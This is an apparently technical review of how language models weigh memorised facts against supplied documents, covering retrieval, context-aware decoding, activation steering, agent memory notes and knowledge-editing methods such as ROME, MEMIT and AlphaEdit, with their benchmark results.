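Each attention sublayer contains many heads, which copy information from earlier tokens in parallel. When the supplied text contradicts a memorised answer, some of the copied information favours the memorised answer and some favours the answer in the text. Fouilhé and colleagues recount that Yu and colleagues identified memory heads, which favour the memorised answer, and other heads that favour the answer in the text. This raised the hope that switching off a few memory heads would make a model follow the text.

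The contributions roughly add up, so a simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose that the model's components add *m* to the score for Warsaw and *c* to the score for London. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of Warsaw is

P(Warsaw) = 1 / (1 + e^(*c* − *m*)).

With *m* = 3 and *c* = 2, Warsaw has a probability of 73%. If one memory head supplies 1.5 of the 3, switching it off reduces the probability to 38%.

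Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that heads do not keep these roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effect of changing several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose *m* and *c* are both 2 in a slightly different prompt, and the same head now supplies 1 of the 2 that favour London. Switching it off then raises the probability of Warsaw from 50% to 73%, the opposite of its earlier effect.

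A likely reason is that a head copies from whichever tokens it attends to. By the middle layers, the representation of "Poland" contains stored information about the country, including its capital, while "London" appears in the prompt. A small change in wording may shift a head's attention from one to the other. If so, "memory" and "context" describe what a head did on a particular prompt rather than a fixed function.

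Fouilhé and colleagues also projected each layer's representation of the last token onto the vocabulary to see where one answer began to score higher than the other. In every model family, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This fits the recall process described earlier, in which the upper layers extract the answer. It also means that information from both the supplied text and the model's memory reaches those layers before the outcome is clear.

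### When memory wins

A model is more likely to keep its memorised answer when the supplied text is implausible. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30. It accepted a document that said 30, but also one that said 45. It rejected documents that said 3, 12 or 300 and returned to its wrong answer of 20. Similarly, when Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer that was a number or date with a name or place, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

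Models are most likely to abandon a correct memory for a document's false answer when that answer is only moderately wrong, because it can still seem plausible. In one test, GPT-4o correctly remembered the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres, but it repeated a document's figure that was one and a half times as large. Models differ considerably in how often they accept a document's false answer. The 2024 Claude Opus did so in 31% of the cases where it had remembered correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

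A model is more likely to give an answer that the supplied text repeats. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model preferred it in 85 to 97% of cases, and further copies added little. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 50% when one passage supported its memorised answer and two contradicted it, and 91% when two supported it and one contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered, as Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its memorised answer came first and 83% when it came last. A search that returns several pages repeating the same misconception could therefore strengthen a memorised false answer, even if it also returns a correct page.

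Models usually favour memory over supplied text when a subject is popular, as the tests with page views and country names suggest, and also when a fact has a history of change. Augenstein reports that supplied text had the least influence on facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint, and the most on facts that never change. The study measured how far the text shifted a model's range of answers, not how often the final answer changed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA, using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a sign of change, but PopQA consists mostly of stable facts such as who directed a film. If Augenstein's result holds more widely, supplied text will have the least influence on questions about current office-holders and owners, where memorised answers most often go out of date.

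Models are also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they are more confident in their own. *ClashEval* found that each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of a model's own answer made it 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues tried to use confidence to choose between the model's answers with and without the document, keeping the one with higher confidence relative to the model's usual level in that condition. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, and it abandoned correct memorised answers for false ones in documents about two thirds less often. But it also kept wrong memorised answers despite correct documents four times as often. The method works when confidence indicates that the model knows the answer, which it does not when the model has memorised a false one.

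## Making a model use the evidence it is given

Many researchers prefer to correct a false answer by supplying evidence rather than by changing what the model has stored. To edit a stored fact, someone must already know that the model gets it wrong, and memorised false answers are hard to spot. A search can fetch evidence for every question, including those nobody has checked. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can inspect, update and delete written notes. But the false answer stays in the weights, so the correction lasts only while the evidence is in the prompt.

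### What retrieval alone achieves

Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question and told them to answer from the passages, or from their own knowledge if the passages didn't help. The table gives percentages of all answers before and after retrieval, with confidence measured by token probability.

| Model | Correct | Confident errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
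| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 → 88.2 | 7.3 → 2.6 | 21.5 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 → 87.6 | 8.3 → 2.7 | 31.6 → 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6 → 81.7 | 14.6 → 4.1 | 31.5 → 14.2 |

With retrieval, confident errors fell by 65 to 72% and other errors by 55 to 69%. This is unusual, because confident errors had been harder to remove with the other remedies the same researchers tried. Retrieval also loses far fewer correct answers than filtering by agreement. Requiring two other models to match Llama's answer left about as many confident errors as retrieval did (2.8%), but only 47% of questions still had a correct answer.

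Retrieval didn't make the remaining errors much easier to spot. About 27% of Llama's errors were confident after retrieval, compared with 25% before, and Qwen's share also barely changed. These totals don't show which confident errors were old answers the models kept despite the evidence and which were new ones taken from the passages. Trivia questions also suit retrieval, because reference works usually contain the answers.

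### Context-aware decoding

Sometimes a model has the right document and still repeats the answer it memorised. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a LLaMA model that was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but answered that Argentina had won twice. The paper's remedy, context-aware decoding, needs no training. It runs the model with and without the document and gives extra weight to words that the document made more likely.

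The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each possible next token,

new logit = (1 + *a*) × logit with context − *a* × logit without context,

where *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a model's old answer has a logit of 2.0 with the document and 3.0 without it, while the new answer has 1.5 with it and 0 without it. If these are the only two candidates, ordinary decoding gives the new answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. With *a* = 0.5, the logits become

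old answer: 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5

new answer: 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25

and the new answer rises to 1/(1 + e^−0.75), or about 68%. The document had already made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely, and the formula exaggerates both changes.

Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of passages in which the answer has been replaced by another name, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. With *a* = 1, LLaMA-30B gave the replacement 38% of the time, up from 10%. Larger OPT models gained more than smaller ones. But the replacements are false, so a model succeeds on this test by copying a false answer from the passage. The formula has no term for whether the document is right, so the probability of the old answer in the worked example would have fallen from 62% to 32% even if that answer had been true.

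The method can even make the right answer less likely when the passage and the model's memory agree on it. Suppose the model is choosing between two names. The right one has a logit of 3.0 both with and without the passage, because the model had already memorised it. The other, which also appears in the passage, has a logit of 2.0 with the passage and 0 without it. Ordinary decoding gives the right name a probability of 73%, but *a* = 0.5 reduces this to 50% and *a* = 1 to 27%. The method favours the other name because the passage raised only that name's logit.

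In a real case from Lee, Park and Lim's *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), a passage about the film *I Love You, Man* listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". When asked who played the character, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named Jones under ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" under context-aware decoding. Across six newer models, context-aware decoding gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary decoding had answered correctly from unaltered passages.

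Lee and colleagues traced part of the damage to the comparison prompt, which removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. They replaced each separately. Replacing the passage with one from another question changed the models' predictions about 22 times as much as replacing the instruction with its opposite. But the instruction's effect was more specific to conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. It shrank by 59% when the two agreed, compared with 31% for the passage's effect. Their method therefore contrasts the instruction at a strength of 1.0 and the passage at 0.5.

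The table gives averages over the six models. In FaithEval, the passages support a false answer, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose it. The other two columns show how closely the words of the model's answer match the expected answer, from 0 to 100.

| Decoding method | FaithEval, false answer chosen | NQ-Swap, match with swapped answer | Unaltered passages, match with true answer |
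|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6 | 56.9 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware | 73.7 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| Contrast with opposite instruction only | 67.8 | 64.3 | 74.7 |
| Contrast with another passage only | 71.1 | 61.0 | 74.4 |
| Both contrasts | 70.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 |

Using both contrasts protects ordinary answers, but it still makes models follow false passages more often. It also takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

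Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested questions paired with passages written to mislead. One passage implied that the Articles of Confederation took effect in 1780, when the correct date is 1781. Scored by exact matching, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60% of the questions correctly without the passage, 36% with it, and 11% when context-aware decoding was also used. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning, the figures were 41%, 51% and 33%. The passages alone lowered accuracy under the first scoring method and raised it under the second, but adding context-aware decoding made the results much worse under both.

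Making a model always favour the document may introduce more errors than it corrects. In *ClashEval*, models seldom kept a wrong answer against a correct document, but often kept a right answer against an altered one. If, for example, a stronger preference for documents corrected 4 more of every 100 wrong answers but overturned 20 more of every 100 right ones, overall accuracy would rise only when the document was right in more than five out of six conflicts. The preference may help more with memorised false answers, because models probably keep these more often than they keep guesses.

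### Steering the model's activations

Simhi and colleagues used steering to help models give answers they had stored. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single steering direction that controls whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They used pairs of prompts, one with a question alone and one with the same question after a false statement. For example, one pair asked for the capital of France with and without first stating that it is Lyon. They averaged the last-token activations for each kind of prompt, at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. They then subtracted the average for prompts with a false statement from the average for questions alone to get the steering direction *v*. As the model answered a new prompt, they added *αv* to the activation at that layer. A positive *α* pushes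 the model towards its memory and a negative one towards the prompt.

The same direction can steer a model towards its memory or towards the prompt. On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 33% to 81% for Gemma-2-9B and from 34% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering towards the prompt raised the share of answers taken from the passage to 55–65% across four models. Two methods that act on attention heads, whose roles can change between prompts, reached 49–54% and 48–67%. Steering one layer did better than the stronger of the two on three of the four models.

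The next table compares the results of steering a model towards the prompt on two kinds of retrieved text. Lou and colleagues describe the documents in RGB as deliberately counterfactual, and count an answer as a success if it follows them. CRAG uses retrieved passages that may be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

| Model | RGB, score before and after | CRAG, score before and after |
|---|---|---|
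| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 |

Steering raised the scores by 5 to 20 points on false documents but by at most 2.5 on the more realistic ones. The realistic task is also harder, since the model has to find the answer in noisy text before following it.

Steering towards the prompt makes the model less accurate even when nothing in the prompt conflicts with its memory. Under the same steering, Llama correctly answered only 86 to 92% of the questions in four sets that it had previously got right. Lou and colleagues built the direction from questions that the model got wrong because of a false passage, although it had firmly memorised the correct answers. The direction therefore separates correct memories from false text, and its effect on firmly memorised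 false answers is largely untested.

### Training a model to rely on its context

Training can change how much a model relies on a passage. In Shi and colleagues' tests with ordinary decoding, FLAN-T5, whose training included Natural Questions, gave the answer swapped into the passage 73% of the time, compared with 10% for LLaMA-30B. Much of this gap reflects general skill at reading passages, because FLAN-T5 also scored 86% on the unaltered passages and LLaMA only 24%. Context-aware decoding raised FLAN-T5's score on swapped passages by 4 points and lowered its score on unaltered ones by 3.

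Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't always teach it to read the document it is given. MemAgent, a system trained by reinforcement learning, reads a long document in segments and updates a set of notes as it goes. *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2026) reports that such systems often answer from pretrained knowledge instead of the document. On one set of questions outside its training data, with documents of 28,000 tokens, MemAgent scored 60.9 out of 100 for matching the expected answers, while a version without the reinforcement learning scored 60.5. A likely reason is that the model gets the same reward whether it read the answer or remembered it.

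Zhao and colleagues trained more directly for reliance on the supplied text, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They studied agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over time and keeps notes for later use. When five open models had stored an older answer in their weights, they still gave it in 5 to 46% of cases with a correct note in the prompt. The models also gave the note's answer to 5 to 24% of questions about a different person or thing, which they could answer correctly without the note. Adding a weight edit to the note raised the rate of these misapplied answers to as much as 49%.

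For each note, the researchers trained two vectors to add to the model's activations. One vector, *v*⁺, makes the note's answer more probable when the question is about the note's subject. The other, *v*⁻, makes the model answer as it would have without the note. A gate compares the activations produced by the question with a stored pattern for the subject, and sets *g* to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The activation *h* then becomes

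*h*′ = *h* + *g v*⁺ + (1 − *g*) *v*⁻.

On CounterFact, a set of invented updates, Qwen3-8B answered 97% of reworded questions from the note with the gated method, up from 88%. It answered 7.5% of unrelated questions from the note, down from 39%. A single vector that always favoured the note left the share for reworded questions at 88% and raised the share for unrelated questions to 43.5%. Across all five models and two question sets, the gated method reduced the rate at which models returned to the older answer to at most 1.5%.

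These are the strongest results here for overriding a stored answer, but the updates were synthetic and the questions were simple. On long conversations, the method raised accuracy only from 33% to 34%, while putting the whole conversation in the prompt gave 60%. Training the vectors takes about 25 seconds per note on one GPU.

The gate tests whether a note is relevant but not whether it is true, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the method also makes agents adopt wrong notes more reliably. This matters because models often write the notes themselves. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that hears that a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The agent might record as a general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches, and leave out that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. Ha, Kim and colleagues examined cases in which an agent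 answered although the conversation did not contain enough evidence, and traced 97.7% of them to the stage when the agent wrote its notes. An agent could also write down a false answer it had memorised and later treat the note as evidence, in which case training it to trust its notes would strengthen the error.

Outdated notes cause a similar problem. When an agent kept both the old and new versions of a fact, Qwen3-8B gave the old one in 53% of its answers about revised facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors made this worse because the vectors for both versions became active at once. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the model decide when a new note replaces an old one. This largely fixed the problem in their main test, but when there were many facts about each subject, Llama wrongly retired 34% of the notes.

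### Choosing between memory and the document

A method could avoid these losses if it chose well between the document and the model's memory. Tao and Agrawal built one that chooses at each token. It compares the model's probabilities with and without the document, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained earlier. If the divergence is at most 0.3, and the top token without the document leads the next by at least 0.30 in probability, the method relies on the model's memory. Otherwise, it relies on the document if the top token with the document leads by at least 0.05. For the remaining 1 to 2% or so of tokens, it uses a form of context-aware decoding.

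The choice depends on the model's confidence, which can be as high for a memorised false answer as for a true one. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 95% as Obama's birthplace and Honolulu 5%. Adding a correct biography to the prompt changes these to 40% and 60%, so ordinary greedy decoding would answer Honolulu. But the divergence is only 0.28 with base-2 logarithms (and lower with natural ones), and without the biography Chicago leads by 0.90. The method therefore answers Chicago, undoing the correction. If the biography had raised Honolulu to 80%, the divergence would be 0.48 and the method would use the biography.

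In Tao and Agrawal's tests, raising the divergence threshold made the rule for keeping memory protect more correct answers but preserve fewer corrections. On questions where the model's memory was wrong and ordinary decoding with the document was right, the rule preserved 90% of the corrections at a threshold of 0.1, but only 45% at 0.5. On questions selected because the model answered them confidently and correctly, it protected 79% of answers from misleading passages at 0.1 and 94% at 0.5. This selection favours the method.

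At the chosen threshold of 0.3, the complete method preserved 97% of corrections. However, Tao and Agrawal had tuned it on the same questions, and a wrong memory in that set could be a guess. A guess usually has a small lead, so the method defers to the document. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how often the method corrects an answer that the model holds with confidence.

The benefit on misleading passages is also uncertain. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on them from 36% to 66% when answers were scored by exact matching, but only from 51.3% to 52.2% when GPT-4o-mini judged them. In a smaller test with 100 questions, accuracy rose from 29% to 31%, still below the 50% the model scored without a passage.

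Choosing the more confident answer had a similar weakness in *ClashEval*. Zhao and colleagues' gate avoids it because the gate depends on the subject of the question, not on the model's confidence. A relevant note can therefore override a firmly stored false answer, but a false note can override a true answer just as easily.

When a model is confidently wrong, a system needs some information about which source is reliable to choose correctly. Lee and colleagues recommend checking passages from uncontrolled sources before using their method, and Zhao and colleagues want a similar check before an agent stores a note. Both leave that check to another part of the system. If the same model checks a document from memory, it may reject one that would have corrected it.

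## Whether editing a stored fact corrects the error

Knowledge editing changes the model itself rather than adding a document to the prompt. Someone who knows that a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace can alter a small part of its weights, or add a small component, so that it answers Honolulu from then on without a document or a search. This takes far less computing than retraining and should leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. Editing helps only with errors that someone has already identified. It corrected nearly all the errors in early tests, but results since 2024 have been much worse, mainly because researchers began to question edited models in more realistic ways.

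### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They ran the model on 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring a middle layer at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the MLP sublayer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's recovered 1.6. This fits the first of the three recall steps described earlier, in which MLP sublayers add information about the subject.

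Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one middle MLP sublayer as a memory. The sublayer turns the subject's representation into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. A weight matrix *W* then converts the key into a value, *Wk*, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. ROME replaces a fact in three steps:

1. It finds the subject's key, *k*\*, by averaging the keys that the model computes at the subject's last token after a set of short random openings.
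2. It searches for a value, *v*\*, that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model doesn't lose track of what the subject is.
3. It changes the matrix so that the key now produces the new value:

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Here *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and *C*⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that those keys seldom use. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a share of the same change, and that share is

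(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Suppose that keys have only two numbers and that *C* has no effect. If the edited subject's key is (0.6, 0.8) and another subject's key is (1, 0), the other subject's share of the change is 60%. Real keys have thousands of numbers and usually overlap much less, but the side effects of editing still come from this overlap.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits that each replace a true fact with a false one to which the model had assigned a lower probability. One edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when the prompt was reworded. On prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer was true, the model still gave that answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared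 with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also succeeded on 100% of the edits, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40%. ROME's edits apply in only one direction, so editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the side effects add up. After 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave only 21% of the new answers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which computes the change for many facts together and spreads it over several layers (six in GPT-J). In each layer the change is

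*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where *K*₁ contains the keys of the new facts, *R* is the difference between the desired values and the current ones, and *C*₀ represents the memories already in the layer. A larger *C*₀ protects old facts better but makes the new ones harder to write. With MEMIT, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the 10,000 new answers. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%, whereas ROME's edits had reduced it to less than 1%.

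Corrections usually arrive over time rather than in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that damage to neighbouring facts grew steadily, though more slowly than with ROME.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀ and compute a projection *P* that removes every direction those keys use, so that *PK*₀ = 0. Applying *ΔP* in place of *Δ* gives

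(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀,

which means that the layer's output for all the sampled facts stays the same. In the two-number example, suppose the sampled keys all lie along the first axis. The projection then discards the first number of every key, and the key (1, 0) receives none of the change. The edited key (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), so the change must be 1.25 times as large to have its full effect. A key that was not in the sample, such as (0.8, 0.6), still receives 75% of it.

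AlphaEdit only partly protects facts about neighbouring subjects. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it preferred the true answer 89% of the time before editing, 68% after AlphaEdit and 52% after MEMIT. On the older GPT-J, MEMIT's edits already worked 98.6% of the time, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve on that rate.

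*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these success rates. It then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent across newer model families.

### Testing edits on real errors

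CounterFact measures whether an edit can make a model give a false answer. Edits in other test sets insert true answers, but the model may already give those answers without the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular sets before any editing.

They therefore built HalluEditBench from errors that models actually make. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata in nine domains, removed those with more than one valid answer, and turned the rest into questions. Each of three models gave more than 12,000 wrong answers, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 per model for editing. They measured five things, which the table illustrates with an edit that changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki.

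| Measure | What the questions test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The question the model got wrong | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? |
| Generalisation | Reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed versions | Is Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist of OpenAI? |
| Portability | Conclusions that take up to six steps | Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? |
| Locality | Other facts about the subject, which should not change | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? |
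| Robustness | Whether the model keeps its answer over ten challenges | A user insists that the answer is wrong |

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods: ROME, MEMIT, three kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L, FT-M and LoRA), and two methods that leave the original weights unchanged, ICE and GRACE. ICE puts the corrected fact in the prompt, while GRACE keeps corrections in a separate lookup table and adjusts the model's activations when a question matches an entry.

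The editing method FT-M scored about 100% on earlier test sets but corrected only about 60% of the real errors of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's scores fell similarly. ICE and GRACE corrected the most errors. When models were asked other versions of the same question, every method except ICE either improved their answers only slightly or, like GRACE, made them worse. Most methods also lowered accuracy on questions that required several steps.

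Locality was also poor. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every method except FT-M and ICE changed more than 60% of the answers to other questions about the same subject. ROME probably does this because two questions that begin with the same subject produce the same key at that subject. Some of the original answers were probably guesses, which any disturbance can change, and some of the changes may be improvements.

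The errors in HalluEditBench include both guesses and memorised false answers, and the scores don't show which kind is harder to correct.

### How earlier tests inflated success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a similar gap and traced its causes. They used six editing methods to try to correct Llama 2 7B on questions it had answered wrongly, taken from three ordinary question sets. After editing, the model answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with success rates of about 96% in earlier work. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

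Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, a way of testing in which the evaluator gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, whatever the model itself produced. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model's first word is "Albert". The evaluator marks that word wrong but continues from "Wilhelm", after which the model may easily produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen". If it does, and each name is one token, the model scores two out of three for an answer it would never have given on its own. The evaluator also stops the model at the length of the correct answer, so any errors the model would have added after that point aren't counted.

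Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. The table arranges their comparisons so that each row adds one change to the row above. The numbers are percentages.

| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method of testing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
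| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

WISE and GRACE both store edits in an added component. GRACE's is a lookup table, which works when the test question is the same as the one in the edit, as in HalluEditBench's efficacy test. Adding instructions to the question is enough to make it miss the entry, which explains why GRACE did so well on HalluEditBench and so badly here.

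For ROME, MEMIT and FT-M, the largest drop came when the model determined where its answer ended. Some edited models gave the right answer and then contradicted it or added something false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right answer. These faults are serious in a product, but they don't mean that the old answer survived. The final row therefore probably understates how often the edit replaced the stored answer, while the original tests clearly overstated it.

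Successive edits did far worse. After 1,000 edits made one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly under the realistic conditions. With FT-M, the average across three models was 40.5%, but the method also changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

### When the old answer comes back

An edit can pass the usual tests and still fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. For example, an edited model correctly completes "The President of the United States is", but returns to its old answer when the prompt begins with a question about whether Joe Biden is the president.

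They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question linking the old answer to the subject. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the old answer again after edits that had all worked with the plain prompt.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
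| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from facts on which a ROME-edited model had reverted to the old answer, so these failure rates do not apply to edited facts in general. They do show that AlphaEdit can score highly on ordinary tests and still often fail on such prompts.

To find the mechanism, the researchers compared the model's activations with and without the opening text. In the early layers, the opening text weakened the new answer in the subject's representation, but the new answer stayed ahead of the old one. The old answer overtook it in later layers, where certain attention heads added the old answer to the last token's representation. Switching off the most prominent of these heads after ROME edits reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. ROME and MEMIT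 change only MLP sublayers, so they do not alter these heads.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge, but their main results don't exclude a simpler explanation. Every opening text contains or describes the old answer, and attention heads can copy an answer from the prompt even if the model has never stored it. Repeating the experiment with a different wrong answer in the opening text would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model adopted that answer just as often, the return of the old one would be little evidence that it was still in the weights.

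Under either explanation, an edited error could return when a search gives the model an accurate document that also mentions the old answer, such as a biography of Obama that mentions Chicago.

### A new fact or a new association

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask whether an edited model has learned a fact at all. They edited 2,000 facts with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and then added "not" to the test prompts. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this as a fact should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

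The table gives AlphaEdit's results on Llama 3 8B for four sets of edits. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the model produced exactly the edited answer.

| Set of edits | Normal edit, normal prompt | Normal edit, prompt with "not" | Edit with "not", normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
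| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

On most sets, the word "not" made little difference, whether it was in the edit or the test. Liu and colleagues argue that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that bypasses the words between them. This could happen in ROME because the method computes the key at the subject's last token, so the edited layer adds the same value at "Darrieux" whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only later computation can account for the word, and a strong enough signal for "English" may overwhelm the effect of "not".

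Part of the problem may be that language models handle negation poorly in general. The smallest model in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, described earlier, also favoured a city that the prompt had ruled out. Wiki-CounterFact is another exception, because none of the nine methods produced the edited answer on more than about 8% of its negated prompts with Llama 3. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that shortcuts are inherent in this kind of editing, although fewer of the edits in that set worked.

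Another test avoids negation by asking the edited model whether the new fact is true. Models often gave the new answer but did not accept it as true. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 86% of Multi-CounterFact prompts but accepted only 31% of the same facts when asked to judge them as true or false. Across the nine methods, acceptance on this set ranged from 27% to 37%.

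Errors such as "Obama was born in Chicago" occur when a model links a subject to an answer so strongly that the link operates whatever the question says. An edit that links Honolulu too strongly to Obama's name could correct his birthplace but also make the model say that he taught law in Honolulu. HalluEditBench's poor locality scores are consistent with this, although they don't show how many of the changed answers matched the edited one.

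### Edits in models that reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives an edit more opportunities to fail. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images. The editing methods tested seemed close to perfect under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each step. When the model wrote its own reasoning, three of the methods (fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE) stopped it from ever producing its normal format of reasoning followed by an answer, and a fourth, GRACE, preserved that format in only 0.5% of outputs. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had tied the format closely to the model's activations, which the edits disturbed.

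A method that puts the new fact in the prompt kept the format in 85.5% of outputs, but the model could still reject the fact. In one case, the new fact was that a picture of a library at Mexico's national university showed Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the building in its reasoning and gave the original answer. On reworded questions with a new picture, the model based its answer on the edited fact 57% of the time when the picture was compatible with the edit, and 11% of the time when the picture contradicted it. The low figure is not simply a failure, because it is sensible to reject a false fact that a photograph contradicts. But it suggests that a model may reason its way back to an old answer if something in the prompt supports it.

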